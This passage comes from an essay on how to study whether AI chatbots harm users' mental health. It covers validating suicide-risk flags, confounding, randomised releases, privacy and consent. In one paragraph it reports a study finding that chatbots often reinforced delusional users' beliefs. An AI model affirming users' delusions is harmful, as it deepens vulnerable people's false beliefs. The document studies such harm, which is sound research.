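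*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule from predictive medical software that is useful when repeating the check after an update. Developers decide in advance how large a decline they will tolerate, then test whether performance has fallen by more than that. An interval from 11% to 21% is too wide to detect a drop of three points. A bridging sample of the participants' conversations can detect smaller changes, and the new interviews show whether users have begun to express distress differently.

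### Why agreement would not show causation

Even if every flagged user turned out to be suicidal and none of the unflagged users did, the assistant could still be blameless, because people who are already suicidal may turn to it for help. Their condition would cause both the flag and the outcome.

Chat histories from people who came to harm cannot solve this problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of users with delusions. Because the study began with people who had delusions, it cannot show how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Studies of improvement have a similar limitation. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. Their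 depression fell substantially within ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group, and people who start using such a product when they feel especially bad often improve anyway. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, also compared Ash users' answers with their own earlier ones, over four weeks.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare research based only on platform data to studying smoking only among cigarette buyers. They outline a year-long study of adolescents who start without depression, including some who rarely or never use chatbots. Researchers would measure use through questionnaires and app logs, record who became depressed, and adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. This would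 give much stronger evidence than comparing flagged with unflagged users. Its weakness is that a teenager might become lonely after the first questionnaire, and that loneliness could lead to both heavy chatbot use and depression.

A randomised release would give the clearest answer about a particular version. A company could give a new model or safety feature to a random half of users first and compare outcomes between the halves. The comparison needs to include everyone in each half, not just flagged users, because the new version may change who gets flagged. If 1% of users report suicidal thoughts in a given week, surveying 50,000 people in each half could reveal a relative difference of about 12% or more. Deaths would be much less practical to compare. With ten million typical American adults in each half, there would be about 240 suicides per half in two months, and chance alone could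 produce a gap of 18%.

Such a trial compares two versions of an assistant, so it can't show whether either is better than no assistant. Even if the new version did better, the old one might still have been better than nothing for people with nobody else to talk to. To test that, researchers could randomly offer access to people who do not yet use an assistant, though many would probably sign up elsewhere during the study.

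Parikh and colleagues suggest using abrupt changes in safety filters as natural experiments when a company will not randomise. It would be useful to track users of another assistant over the same weeks for comparison. Relying on before-and-after figures alone is risky because companies often change a product in response to harm. Abraham and colleagues encountered this problem with self-driving cars. Uber halted testing within nine days of a fatal crash, so data from the following months reflected both the crash and the halt.

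### Privacy and access to company data

The validation study does not need a file that joins people's chats to their psychiatric records, and such a file would be very damaging if it leaked. The company could send a trusted third party only a coded identifier and a yes-or-no flag, the clinicians could send only their judgement, and researchers could receive the matched results without names or chats. People in small groups could still be identifiable. The Danish team, for example, was not allowed to describe the exact symptoms of its 38 cases because someone might have recognised the patients.

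Sehgal and colleagues object to silent screening of private histories, partly because their own predictions were so weak. Consent resolves much of this objection only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Sona told users that a clinician might contact them, yet interviewees who remembered the notice were still surprised when one did. One interviewee suggested a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service. That page should also say that police might visit, since one of Sona's alerts led to a police visit to a user who then denied any suicidal intent.

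Asking for consent will also exclude some of the people at greatest risk. Parikh and colleagues call for laws that require companies to share data through privacy-preserving systems, which could make samples more complete but would give users less choice. It seems better to start with a study of users who consent. Researchers could compare participants with everyone else using aggregate figures from the company, such as flag rates and hours of use by age group, without reading the chats of people who refused.

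Outside researchers can do part of this work without the company by asking people to donate their chat histories, as Sehgal and colleagues did. But a downloaded history does not normally show which messages the company's classifier flagged. Researchers could run a public classifier over the donated text, but that would test the public classifier rather than the company's. To test a published trigger rate, they need the company to supply the flags from its live system, the classifier version and threshold, and a random sample of users to invite. Drug regulators can require manufacturers to report safety data after a medicine goes on sale, but Parikh and colleagues note that AI companies control the data others need to study their products.
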